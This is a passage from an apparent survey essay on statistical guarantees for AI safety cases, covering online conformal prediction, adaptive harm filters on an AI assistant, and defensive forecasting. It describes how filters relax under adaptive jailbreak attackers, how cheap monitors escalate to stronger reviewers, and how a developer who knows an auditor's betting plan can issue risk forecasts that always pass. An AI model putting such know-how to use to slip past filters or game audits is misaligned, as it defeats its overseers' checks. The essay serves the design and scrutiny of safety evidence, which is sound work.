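A large step lets the system respond quickly when conditions change, but it also makes the threshold swing. Gibbs and Candès used a small step, 0.005, to predict the daily volatility of stock prices with a 10% error target. At that setting, their theorem allows the number of misses to differ from the target number by up to 181, which is large compared with the roughly 50 misses expected over two years. The method stayed much closer to the target than that. Its error frequency over two-year periods was within the range expected from independent errors at 10%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed level failed. They report good results for all 12 stocks they examined. These results are encouraging for stock prices, but they do not follow from the theorem, so a safety case would need similar evidence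 for its own system.

With a constant step, the threshold never settles. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that even for independent draws from a fixed source, the chance of covering the next answer keeps returning to values at or near both 0 and 1. They recommend steps that shrink over time, for instance in proportion to $t^{-0.6}$. If the source is stable and the model converges, the coverage in each round then approaches the target. They compared both versions on electricity demand in New South Wales and on a standard set of images. The long-run coverage of the two was indistinguishable in their plots, but coverage in individual rounds fluctuated far more with the constant step.

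However, shrinking steps weaken the worst-case guarantee. The slack becomes $(B+\eta_1)/\eta_T$, where $\eta_T$ is the latest step. With $B = 1$ and $\eta_t = t^{-0.6}$, it is about 502 errors after 10,000 rounds, compared with 21 for a constant step of 0.05. A filter with tiny steps would also react slowly to a new jailbreak. The operator can return to larger steps when it suspects a change, but each reset loosens the general bound.

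The step size remains hard to choose in practice. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, call the original method highly sensitive to it and list several later methods meant to address this. Better tuning has limits, since Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that very tight control of the long-run frequency necessarily reduces accuracy in individual rounds.

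### Conformal decision theory

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule directly to decisions, without prediction sets. The system has a parameter $\lambda_t$ that controls how bold or cautious its decisions are. After each round, the parameter changes by $\eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$, where $\ell_t$ is the loss, between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the target.

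Their theorem requires decisions to be "eventually safe". There must be a setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ such that, if the dial stays at or below it for $K$ rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever happens. If the dial starts no more than one step below that setting, then for every $T \ge K$

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t \le \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{T}.$$

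Like the filter's bound, this is only an upper limit. The condition is more realistic than the filter's, because caution may take $K$ rounds to have an effect. For instance, a moving robot cannot always change course within one time step.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a crowded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest pedestrian. They compared their controller with a planner that ignored pedestrians, one that always stayed far from them, and one that steered around prediction sets built with adaptive conformal inference.

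| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | none | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Avoids prediction sets | 0, 0.01, 0.1 | 24.7–27.2 s | yes, in all three runs | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Conformal controller | 100, 500, 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | no, in all three runs | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m |
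| Always cautious | none | never arrived | no | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

With a large enough step, the controller had no collisions and was faster than the planner that uses prediction sets. It is faster because it responds only to prediction errors that affect the robot's own path, whereas the other planner enlarges its sets even after mispredicting someone far away.

But every planner in the table kept an average distance well above two metres, including those that hit somebody. So the average distance, which the theorem controls, did not separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. The controller's three collision-free runs are an experimental result from one scene, and a safety case would have to present them that way.

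### What the operator has to supply

The pathwise guarantee assumes nothing about users, but it assumes a good deal about the operator.

**Every error must come to light.** The rule treats an undetected error as a success and relaxes the filter. If reviewers find only half of the harmful outputs, the limit applies to the half they find, and the true number can reach $0.02m + 42$. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, give a general bound for prediction sets. With $M$ missed errors and $F$ false reports, the slack grows by

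$$|F - M| + \max\{\alpha M,\ (1-\alpha)F\}.$$

False reports have the opposite effect to missed errors. When Wang and colleagues randomly flipped reports in an image-classification task, the prediction sets became needlessly large. A filter with a 1% target would drift towards its strictest setting if reviewers raised false alarms in more than 1% of rounds. One of Wang and colleagues' remedies is to override any report that the current threshold makes impossible.

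Most operators cannot review every output. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) leaves the setting unchanged in rounds without feedback, and extends the guarantee to those rounds only by assuming that feedback is missing completely at random. Reviewing only the outputs that users complain about would not meet this condition. For the filter, reviewing a random 1% of rounds would bound the expected number of errors by $\alpha m + 2{,}100$. This guarantee is probabilistic, and its constant term is 100 times what it would be if every round were reviewed.

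In some systems nobody ever checks a released output. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. One example it gives is language model monitoring, where a monitor that takes little compute handles most inputs and passes some to a person or a stronger model. In each round, the method either issues a prediction or asks for the label. Over $T$ rounds, it asks in a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of them on average, and its expected coverage falls short of the desired level by an amount of order $T^{-1/3}$. For a million rounds, that means an average of 10,000 label requests and a shortfall of the order of one percentage point. The theorem requires the sequence of inputs to be fixed in advance, which excludes an attacker who chooses each prompt after seeing how the system answered the last one.

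**Feedback must arrive quickly.** El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a rule for outcomes that become known $\tau$ rounds later. With $\tau = 5$, the result of round 1 sets the level for round 6, the result of round 2 sets it for round 7, and so on. The rule thus splits into $\tau$ separate sequences, each with its own slack. If all of them start at the same nominal level $\alpha_1$ and use step size $\gamma$, the bound is

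$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \tau \cdot \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\ 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma\, T}.$$

For the filter, the same construction turns a slack of 21 errors into $21\tau$, or 2,100 if labels take 100 rounds. Using a single strictness setting and updating it whenever a label arrives reduces the slack to about $20 + \tau$, or 120 in this example, because at most $\tau - 1$ errors can still be awaiting their labels when the filter closes. But $\tau$ can be in the thousands for a busy service, which may release that many outputs before a reviewer has read the first. El Halabi and Brandt's simulations suggest that the delay should be judged against how long past errors remain informative. By that standard, labels that take a week are of little use against a jailbreak that spreads in a day.

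**The strictest setting must prevent errors.** If harm can still occur there, the strictness rises without limit and the errors continue. Eventual safety relaxes this a little, because the fallback may fail as long as its average loss stays within the target. That has to be checked empirically, because the theorem doesn't establish it. Lekeufack and colleagues report that pedestrians in the robot experiment sometimes ran into the robot while it was stationary, so even stopping, which seemed an obvious fallback, did not prevent every collision. Refusal is usually harmless for a chat assistant, but it may not be for an agent halfway through a change to a live database. Passing the case to a person helps only if that person has time to review it properly.

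**The rule must stay in force.** Each time an operator resets the strictness to 0 after a model update, the guarantee allows another 21 errors of slack, so ten updates allow 210.

An operator who meets all four conditions can claim that the filter will release at most 121 harmful outputs in the next 10,000 rounds, whatever users send.

### Errors that the rule itself creates

The rule lowers the filter's strictness by 0.0005 after every round without an error. Even if a strictness of 0.5 would block every harmful draft, the filter keeps relaxing until harmful outputs get through at about the target rate, or until it is fully open. For a service with a million rounds a day and a 1% target, that could mean 10,000 harmful outputs a day that a filter fixed at 0.5 would have prevented.

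Lekeufack and colleagues simulated stock trading with a 25% limit on yearly losses and gave the trading agent a poor forecast of returns. The controller respected the limit, but its losses stayed close to it, while those of the agent with adaptive prediction sets stayed well below. A trader may be content with this, since risk brings returns. In a safety case, the developer would have to defend the target as a rate of harm it is willing to cause, because it could not claim that the system will probably stay far below that rate.

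A one-sided version of the rule avoids most of this. The operator first finds a strictness that performs well on calibration data, say 0.6. The rule still tightens the filter after errors, but never relaxes it below 0.6. The upper limit still holds, and the slack falls from 21 errors to 9 because the filter starts closer to its strictest setting. The system will block more harmless drafts than under the original rule.

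The operator can also rule out relaxation by setting $\alpha = 0$. Each error then raises the strictness by 0.05, and nothing lowers it. Starting from 0, the filter can release at most 20 harmful outputs in its lifetime, and starting from 0.6, at most 8. This limits the total number of errors rather than their frequency, which is far easier to use when each error does serious harm. The drawback is that anyone who gets that many harmful outputs through the filter shuts the service down until the operator decides to reopen it and accept a new allowance of errors.

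## View three: the guarantee only describes the record

The update rule keeps errors near the target by adjusting after each one. Sceptics accept the theorem but deny that it is a forecast. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys algorithms of this kind, which derive each prediction from past mistakes. It argues that good scores for such algorithms need not reflect any knowledge of what comes next.

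Perdomo and Recht give the example of a basketball player's free throws. A forecaster uses the share of past throws that went in as the probability that the next one will. The calculation works for any sequence of throws, but the forecast also relies on a belief that the player will keep shooting as before. No statistic of the past throws can establish that belief, which Perdomo and Recht call the inductive assumption. They consider it "fundamentally unrelated" to any theorem about the sequence that actually occurs. If they are right, a developer who cites such a theorem in a safety case must argue separately that the future will resemble the past.

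### Repeating the last outcome

Let $y_t$ be 1 if an event occurs in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the forecast. Suppose the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. The forecaster keeps a running total of $y_t - p_t$, which is positive when the forecasts have been too low. If the total is positive, the next forecast is 1; otherwise it is 0. Starting from a forecast of 0, this strategy simply repeats the last outcome, so that $p_t = y_{t-1}$. Write $\bar p$ and $\bar y$ for the average forecast and the average outcome over $T$ rounds. Nearly everything then cancels:

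$$\bar y - \bar p = \frac{(y_1 + \dots + y_T) - (0 + y_1 + \dots + y_{T-1})}{T} = \frac{y_T}{T}.$$

The two averages therefore differ by at most $1/T$. No algorithm can guarantee a difference below $1/(2T)$, because the outcome comes after the forecast. By this test, repeating the last outcome is close to the best possible strategy. But if the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, every forecast from the second round onwards is as wrong as it can be. After 1,000 rounds, the forecasts still average 0.499 and the outcomes 0.5.

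A more demanding test compares the forecaster with a group of $N$ experts. Perdomo and Recht give an algorithm whose average squared error over $T$ rounds is at most $\log(N)/(2T)$ higher than the best expert's on every sequence. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, that margin is about 0.0001. But if all ten experts are poor, the forecaster can satisfy this bound and be just as poor. In *Calibrated Games* (2026), Recht adds that a forecaster can do well at weather or election forecasting without knowing anything about either, as long as the scoring method is fixed in advance.

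### Coverage without looking at an outcome

Their second example concerns prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. The forecaster tracks the share of rounds covered so far. If it is at or below 90%, the next set contains every possible answer; otherwise, the next set is empty. The full set always covers the outcome and the empty set never does, so the forecaster can track coverage without looking at any outcomes. After the first round, the sets repeat in a cycle of one empty set and nine full ones, and coverage converges to exactly 90%.

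Perdomo and Recht conclude that this "definitely has nothing to do with uncertainty quantification". They note that in 2022 Osbert Bastani and co-authors pointed out a similar problem with online prediction intervals.

An equivalent for the AI assistant's filter is a timer that opens the filter completely in every hundredth round and closes it in the other 99. Whatever users send, the number of errors in any $m$ rounds is at most $0.01m + 1$. The adjustable filter's limit was $0.01m + 21$, so the timer has the better guarantee even though it uses no information about the drafts. But it blocks 99% of harmless drafts, and an attacker who learns the schedule can send a request whenever the filter is open.

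This example doesn't refute the second view, because the limit on future errors is real as long as the timer runs. But the limit comes entirely from blocking, so a developer may cite it as a cap on harmful outputs but not as evidence that the filter recognises harm. To show that the filter recognises harm, the developer would have to show that it blocks harmful drafts much more often than harmless ones at the same strictness.

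One reply is to require the target coverage within groups of rounds as well as overall. The groups must be able to depend on both the input and the prediction, because a forecaster could otherwise run one nine-to-one schedule for coding requests and another for medical questions. The schedule fails this requirement because coverage is 100%, rather than the required 90%, among the rounds with an all-inclusive set.

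Perdomo and Recht present an algorithm that meets such requirements in expectation by choosing randomly between two neighbouring thresholds. They assume that outcomes do not concentrate too heavily around any single value, but the distribution may otherwise change arbitrarily from round to round. An operator could group rounds by the filter's strictness, so that rounds with a closed filter no longer offset errors made with an open one.

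This reply is weak for small groups because the guarantee is imprecise there. The slack is of order $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ total rounds, however small the group is. With a million rounds, that is about 1,000 errors, which is ten percentage points of coverage in a group with 10,000 rounds.

### What tight control costs

Even without a trivial schedule, a record's error count can be closer to its target than independent errors would plausibly produce. If every round independently has a true error probability of 10%, the number of errors in $T$ rounds has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \cdot 0.9 \cdot T}$, which is 300 for a million rounds. The update rule with a constant step of 0.05 keeps the number within 21 of its target of 100,000. Independent errors would end up that close only about 6% of the time, and would almost never stay that close throughout. Such a record is therefore evidence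 that the rule was in use, not that each set had a 90% chance of covering the answer.

Gui and colleagues work out what this exactness costs. They consider methods that satisfy

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - \alpha)\right| \le \kappa\, T^{1-\beta} \quad \text{for every } T \text{ and every sequence,}$$

where a larger $\beta$, between 0 and 1, means tighter control. The rule with a constant step has $\beta = 1$. They then suppose that the data are in fact independent draws from a fixed source, and compare each method with an oracle, an ideal forecaster whose coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ in every round given the past. The disagreement is the number of rounds in which one of the two makes an error and the other does not. It is a measure of round-by-round accuracy, because on average it is at least as large as the sum of the gaps between the conditional risk and $\alpha$.

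The smallest disagreement that any method can guarantee grows like $T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}$. Disagreement of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable even without a limit on the record, because the method must learn the distribution from data. The behaviour changes abruptly (a phase transition) at $\beta = 1/2$ because the permitted deviation is then also of order $\sqrt{T}$, the size of the natural fluctuation. Natural records mostly fit within the limit when $\beta$ is below this value, but when it is above, the method has to keep departing from the right prediction set to bring the record back within the limit.

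The table gives orders of magnitude for a million rounds, omitting all constants. Its last column is for the update rule with decaying steps, except in the bottom row, where the step is constant.

| $\beta$ | Permitted deviation | Smallest possible disagreement | Disagreement of the update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15,800 | 1,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 15,800 | 126,000 |
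| 1 | 1 | a fixed share of all rounds | a fixed share of all rounds |

A different method achieves the smallest possible order. It uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the next outcome could break the limit. It issues the all-inclusive set if another miss would break the limit, and the empty set if another hit would. Perdomo and Recht's schedule uses the same two sets, but here they are a last resort. Gui and colleagues simulated 500 runs of 250,000 rounds with a 10% error target. At $\beta = 0.3$ the penalty from the overrides was almost zero, while at $\beta = 0.7$ it grew roughly like $T^{0.7}$.

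Decaying step sizes are a partial answer to the sceptics, because they can bring the coverage in each round to the target when the source is stable. A rule that does this has learned something from the data, which a fixed schedule cannot do. But the answer still relies on the inductive assumption that the source will stay stable.

The downside is also smaller in a safety case, which needs only the upper limit on errors. Gui and colleagues allow the upper and lower limits to differ, and the looser one determines the order of the disagreement. With no lower limit, the disagreement stays at order $\sqrt{T}$ even when the upper limit is very tight. However, such a limit applies only to the total since the start. After 100,000 rounds without an error at a 1% target, the filter could make about 1,000 errors in a row and still meet the limit. An operator worried about sudden attacks should prefer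 the update rule with a floor on strictness, because its limit applies to every window.

### Coverage in each round

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose judging methods by a measure that trivial schedules fail. It adds up the gap between the conditional risk and the target in each round:

$$\text{regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E\,\big|P(e_t = 1 \mid \text{past data}) - \alpha\big| .$$

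In the nine-to-one schedule, the gap is 0.1 in nine rounds out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth. The average gap is 0.18, so the regret after a million rounds is 180,000, even though long-run coverage is perfect. Liang and colleagues prove that a small average gap implies good long-run coverage, and that the converse is false.

The paper's own method, DriftOCP, keeps a threshold for a while and monitors the errors. If the number of errors over any recent stretch differs from the target by much more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and starts a new calibration. If the distribution changes abruptly $N$ times, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method that sets its threshold from past scores can do substantially better. For three changes in a million rounds, that means an average gap on the order of 0.2 percentage points.

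The constants behind this result are large. With a 10% error target and no earlier alarm, one monitoring period begins at round 9,841. At the alarm level in the theorem, about 7,500 consecutive misses in that period would be needed to trigger an alarm. An operator would need a far more sensitive alarm and separate evidence that it works.

The theorem also assumes that the data in different rounds are independent. An attacker who writes each prompt after reading the last response violates this assumption. Liang and colleagues therefore get a more informative guarantee by assuming more about the source. This fits Perdomo and Recht's claim that knowledge of the next round has to come from an assumption.

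### From the record to the next case

Perdomo and Recht also show how much a single assumption can add, namely that the cases are independent draws from a fixed source. They use online-to-batch conversion, which runs an online method on $n$ cases and saves the prediction rule it used in each round. One of these $n$ rules, picked at random, is then applied to a new case.

It works because each rule depended only on earlier cases, so the case it then faced was a fair test. Let $\omega$ be the quantity that the online method controls, such as $e - \alpha$, and suppose that its total over $n$ rounds is at most $R(n)$ in size on every sequence. Then

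$$\big|E[\omega(\text{new case})]\big| \le \frac{R(n)}{n},$$

averaged over the data, the new case and the random choice of rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data actually drawn, the expected value given those data satisfies

$$\big|E[\omega(\text{new case}) \mid \text{data}]\big| \le \frac{R(n)}{n} + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta) + \log|\Omega|}{n}} .$$

Here $B$ is the largest size that $\omega$ can have, and $|\Omega|$ is the number of such quantities the method controls at once.

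For the filter, $R(n)$ is 21 and there is only one quantity. The same argument works for the upper limit alone. After 10,000 rounds at a 1% target, the error probability on a new case is at most 1.21% on average over the data. With 95% confidence over the data drawn, it is at most 5.0%, and the sharper, one-sided form of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality lowers this to 2.4%. This is a bound on future risk, and the pathwise guarantee has become a training-conditional one. The developer must defend the assumption of independent draws, just as a developer using split conformal prediction must defend exchangeability.

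The bound applies to a randomly chosen past setting, which may differ greatly from the current one. After a quiet period, the current filter may be very lenient. If the model and its harm scores have not changed, the operator can instead fix the filter at a setting at least as strict as 90% of the past settings. Each of those past settings had an error probability at least as high as the fixed filter's, so the fixed filter's error probability is at most 2.4% divided by 0.9, or about 2.7%.

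However, conversion cannot make an uninformative method informative. Applied to the nine-to-one schedule, it gives a random choice between a set containing every possible answer and an empty set. This choice covers the answer with 90% probability for every individual input and every distribution, so it satisfies the condition that no useful method can meet, but its sets have infinite expected length.

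### Do marginal guarantees help people decide?

Early in 2024, Recht raised more practical objections to conformal prediction on his blog. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman summarised and answered them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024). Recht objected that decision-makers want a guarantee for the case in front of them, not an average. He also argued that acting on a prediction often changes the cases that follow, which undermines exchangeability. And he thought researchers cared too much about having a guarantee and too little about whether the ranges were useful. Two data points are enough to guarantee 95% coverage, for instance, because the guarantee does not limit the width of the range.

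Recht's most radical objection was about recourse, the chance to correct a bad decision later. With several stages of recourse, he wrote, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". Being able to act when a prediction turns out wrong is what matters.

Hullman accepted the limitations but disagreed with the conclusion. Since no method captures all uncertainty, she would ask whether people decide better with prediction sets than with whatever they would otherwise have. Her example is a doctor diagnosing a skin condition with help from a neural network. A list of possible diagnoses that gets longer when the model is less certain might remind a hurried doctor of a condition they had overlooked. It might also distract them with diagnoses that don't apply. In a follow-up post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), she described herself as more open-minded than Recht about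 conformal prediction and conformal risk control, and interested in how people use the sets.

A commenter on Hullman's first post described a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. The trial therefore supports varying the size of the set with the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the guarantee itself helped.

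On recourse, the statistician Andrew Gelman replied in the comments that Recht's argument suits a long series of low-stakes decisions better than one big decision. His example was a candidate with a predicted vote share of 49% and a standard deviation of three points. The point prediction is that the candidate loses, but under a normal distribution the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning. I find this distinction persuasive for AI safety too. A user can resubmit a harmless request that the filter blocked, but an operator cannot recall dangerous instructions once somebody has copied them.

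### Common misreadings of coverage

Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists several misreadings of these guarantees in medical papers. The first is that conformal prediction measures the uncertainty for an individual patient. Hullman cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that credits it with "personalized measures of uncertainty". The method uses information about the patient to construct the set, but this does not guarantee coverage for that patient. A safety case would repeat the mistake if it treated a 1% error rate across all requests as a 1% risk for a particular request.

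Two other misreadings concern changes in the data. The score compares a candidate answer with the model's prediction, but some papers describe it as a measure of how unusual a new patient is, as if the method could detect a change in the population. A model can make a confident prediction about a kind of patient it has never seen. Other papers wrongly suggest that newer methods can tolerate some changes without further assumptions. Hullman points out that users of these methods still have to choose which kinds of change to protect against. For the filter, that could mean naming possible changes in the mix of requests before the next jailbreak appears.

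The fourth misreading is too pessimistic. Critics sometimes treat every conformal method as offering only the basic marginal guarantee, and ignore methods with guarantees for classes or groups. A reviewer of a safety case should therefore check which guarantee the developer proved.

A commenter on Hullman's earlier post also warned that when a prediction set contains only one answer, people may wrongly assume that answer is right at least as often as the coverage level. Suppose half of all cases get a single answer that is right 82% of the time, and the other half get longer lists that contain the right answer 98% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but anyone who acts only on the single answers will be wrong in 18% of those cases.

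### From a prediction set to an action

A user who reads the guarantee correctly must still decide what to do with the prediction set. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the value of prediction sets for human decisions "elusive" because it is unclear how coverage relates to people's goals and strategies. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and studies how to act well when a set with a coverage guarantee is the only reliable information available.

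A cautious user can choose an action whose loss is at most $L$ for every answer in the set. If the loss can never exceed $M$, and the set misses the true answer with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$E[\text{loss}] \le L + \alpha\,(M - L).$$

Coverage is quite useful here if the loss from a miss is only slightly larger than the loss from a hit. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $L = 1$ and $M = 2$, the expected loss is at most 1.05. If $M = 1{,}000$, the limit rises to about 51, and almost all of it comes from cases where the true answer is outside the set.

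## View four: a forecast is judged by betting against it

As the sceptics point out, a forecaster who knows the test in advance can pass it without knowing what comes next. The fourth view replaces the test with an opponent who bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply. Any winnings count as evidence that the forecasts are bad. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who also began the work on conformal prediction, have built a theory of probability on this idea. *Probability and Finance* (Shafer and Vovk, 2001) applies it to open processes, which are exposed to influences that nobody can model even with probabilities. An AI assistant whose users keep inventing new attacks is plausibly such a process.

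### The game round by round

The game has three players. Forecaster states probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, and Reality is a name for whatever determines the outcomes. Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 in play money. For the filtered assistant, a round goes as follows.

1. Forecaster announces a probability $f_t$ that the round will end in an error.
2. Skeptic buys any number $s_t$ of tickets. Each ticket costs $f_t$ and pays 1 if an error occurs. A negative number means that Skeptic sells tickets, which is a bet that no error will occur.
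3. Reality produces the outcome, $e_t = 1$ for an error and $e_t = 0$ otherwise.
4. Skeptic's capital changes to $K_t = K_{t-1} + s_t\,(e_t - f_t)$.

Skeptic may never place a bet that could make the capital negative. Suppose the forecast is 1% and Skeptic, starting with a capital of 1, buys ten tickets for a total of 0.10. The capital becomes 10.9 after an error and 0.9 otherwise. If the forecast is right, the expected capital is still 1, so the bet is fair.

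A Skeptic who suspects that the true error rate is 3% can spend about 2% of the capital on tickets each round. An error then triples the capital, and a round without one reduces it by 2%. The table shows the capital for two possible logs.

| Rounds | 3 errors per 100 rounds | 1 error per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 14 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 52 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 193 | 0.03 |

*Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) suggests interpreting such numbers with a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Evidence against the forecasts is substantial when the capital is above about 3.2, strong above 10, very strong above 32 and decisive above 100. Four hundred rounds are therefore enough to discredit a 1% forecast when the actual frequency is 3%.

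*Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer, 2024) gives rules for keeping the test fair. Skeptic cannot bring in new money after a loss, and must report the final capital even if it was higher earlier. Someone who makes several bets against the same forecaster must pool them. If an auditor starts ten bets with 1 unit of capital each, and one grows to 50 while the others lose everything, the score is 50/10 = 5.

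*A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) points out that Forecaster can give one probability at a time without a joint distribution for all the outcomes. A developer could therefore revise its forecast after every model update, and an auditor could keep betting without restarting the test.

### Ville's inequality and Cournot's principle

Skeptic may also get rich by luck. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this happens. If the forecasts are the true conditional probabilities, then for any $c \ge 1$

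$$P(K_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

To see why, suppose Skeptic stops betting as soon as the capital reaches $c$. Every bet is fair, so the expected capital stays at 1. If Skeptic reached $c$ with a probability above $1/c$, the expected capital would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. With $c = 100$, the probability that Skeptic ever finds decisive evidence against correct forecasts is therefore at most 1%, however long the game lasts.

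The inequality shows that a large capital is improbable if the forecasts are right. To count a large capital against the forecasts, we also need Cournot's principle, which says that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. On this account, probabilities have empirical meaning only through such predictions. A single forecast of a 1% chance of error cannot be refuted, because it is compatible with either outcome. But if a forecaster gives 1% in each of 10,000 rounds, the probability of more than 200 errors is below one in a trillion. If more than 200 occur, we reject the forecasts.

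Shafer notes that some philosophers ridicule the principle, although mathematicians from Jacob Bernoulli to Andrei Kolmogorov have endorsed some form of it. Critics often object that improbable events happen all the time, since any particular log of 10,000 rounds was improbable beforehand. But the principle requires naming the event in advance, and the game ensures this because Skeptic has to bet before the outcome. Cournot's principle is the special case where Skeptic stakes the whole capital on an event of probability $\alpha$, which multiplies it by $1/\alpha$ if the event happens.

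Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018) explain in *Defensive Forecasting* that the converse also holds. For any event to which the forecasts assign a probability below $\varepsilon$, Skeptic has a strategy that ends with more than $1/\varepsilon$ if the event happens. An auditor can therefore carry out any ordinary statistical test by betting.

Vovk emphasises that we are often justified in rejecting a probability statement but, outside trivial cases, never in accepting one. A betting test can likewise discredit forecasts but not confirm them, since an auditor who places no bets finishes with the starting capital of 1 however bad the forecasts are. So if a safety case cites risk forecasts that survived such a test, a reviewer should ask who placed the bets and how hard they tried to win.

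### Defensive forecasting

Suppose now that Skeptic must reveal the plan for each round before Forecaster speaks. The plan is a function $S_t(f)$, the number of tickets Skeptic will buy at each possible price $f$, and it must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the bet. Vovk and colleagues prove that Forecaster can then keep Skeptic's capital from ever growing, whatever Reality does. Their proof has three cases:

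- If $S_t(f) = 0$ at some price, Forecaster announces that price and Skeptic places no bet.
- If $S_t$ is positive at every price, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that pay at most 1.
- If $S_t$ is negative at every price, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic gives tickets away and cannot gain from them.

These are all the cases, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero.

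Defensive forecasting requires Skeptic's bets to vary continuously with the forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid constructed a sequence in which the event occurs whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and does not occur otherwise. A Skeptic who buys when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells otherwise wins every round, but this strategy is discontinuous at 0.5. Against fine-grained continuous bets, the defensive forecasts approach 0.5, and Vovk and colleagues argue that nobody who reads forecasts with finite precision could then detect the failure. Randomising the forecasts is another solution. Vovk and Shafer (2005) prove in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* that forecasts with a random element can pass any given battery of statistical tests.

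The quality of the forecasts depends on the bets they defend against. If Skeptic only checks whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the method produces the useless forecasts of 0 and 1 that Perdomo and Recht later discussed. Vovk and colleagues noticed this themselves and wrote that Forecaster "fulfils his task too well". They therefore let Skeptic's bet depend on the forecast:

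$$S_t(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} k(f, f_i)\,(e_i - f_i),$$

where $k(f, f_i)$ is large when the two forecasts are close. Skeptic buys tickets at price $f$ if past forecasts near $f$ were too low, and sells if they were too high. Forecaster looks for a price at which these past deviations cancel.

On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts of the resulting algorithm, K29, were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the share of ones so far. The random bits were followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change. After the second they rose, but paused around 0.5. K29 adapts only after outcomes have changed, so its first forecasts after a new jailbreak would still reflect the old conditions.

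The idea is older than its name. In 1976, Leonid Levin proved that for any test of a certain general kind, some forecast passes it whatever happens, although his universal version is not computable. Akimichi Takemura proved a general version for the betting game in 2004. *Predictions as statements and decisions* (Vovk, 2018) describes Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's pioneering work on calibration as completely independent of Levin's. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2018) applies the method to forecasters who compete with a group of experts. The method achieves the same error margin as Perdomo and Recht's algorithm, even if the experts adjust their advice to the forecaster's own prediction.

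The theorem implies that a developer who knows the auditor's continuous betting plan can issue risk forecasts on which the auditor never gains, even if the developer has learned nothing about the system. The auditor should therefore keep the plan secret and use information that the developer's forecasts ignore, such as early signs that a jailbreak is spreading.

### What Shafer and Vovk conclude

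In defensive forecasting, Forecaster wins without a model of Reality. Shafer and Vovk see this as a discovery about when good forecasting is possible, though it might look like a defeat for the betting view. In *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment* (2008), Shafer concludes that the crucial question is whether there is an agreed repetitive structure, and that a valid objective model is unnecessary. Shafer adds that we need judgements of independence outside such structures.

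Shafer (2010), in *Betting interpretations of probability*, adds feedback as a condition, holding that good probability forecasts are possible when events repeat and the forecaster learns the outcomes. He reserves the word "causal" for probabilities that make good long-run predictions without feedback. A filter's ordinary errors are well suited to forecasting with feedback because they recur and a reviewer labels them, whereas a catastrophe that has never happened provides neither repetition nor feedback.

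In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk distinguishes three kinds of prediction: statements about reality, which a test can show to be false; predictions that aim only to match observed frequencies; and mere decisions, which can be good or bad but never true or false. Vovk treats statements as more fundamental than frequency predictions and, like the sceptics, holds that matching frequencies is not enough for good forecasts. For example, if outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, a constant forecast of one half matches the frequencies perfectly but is still a poor forecast.

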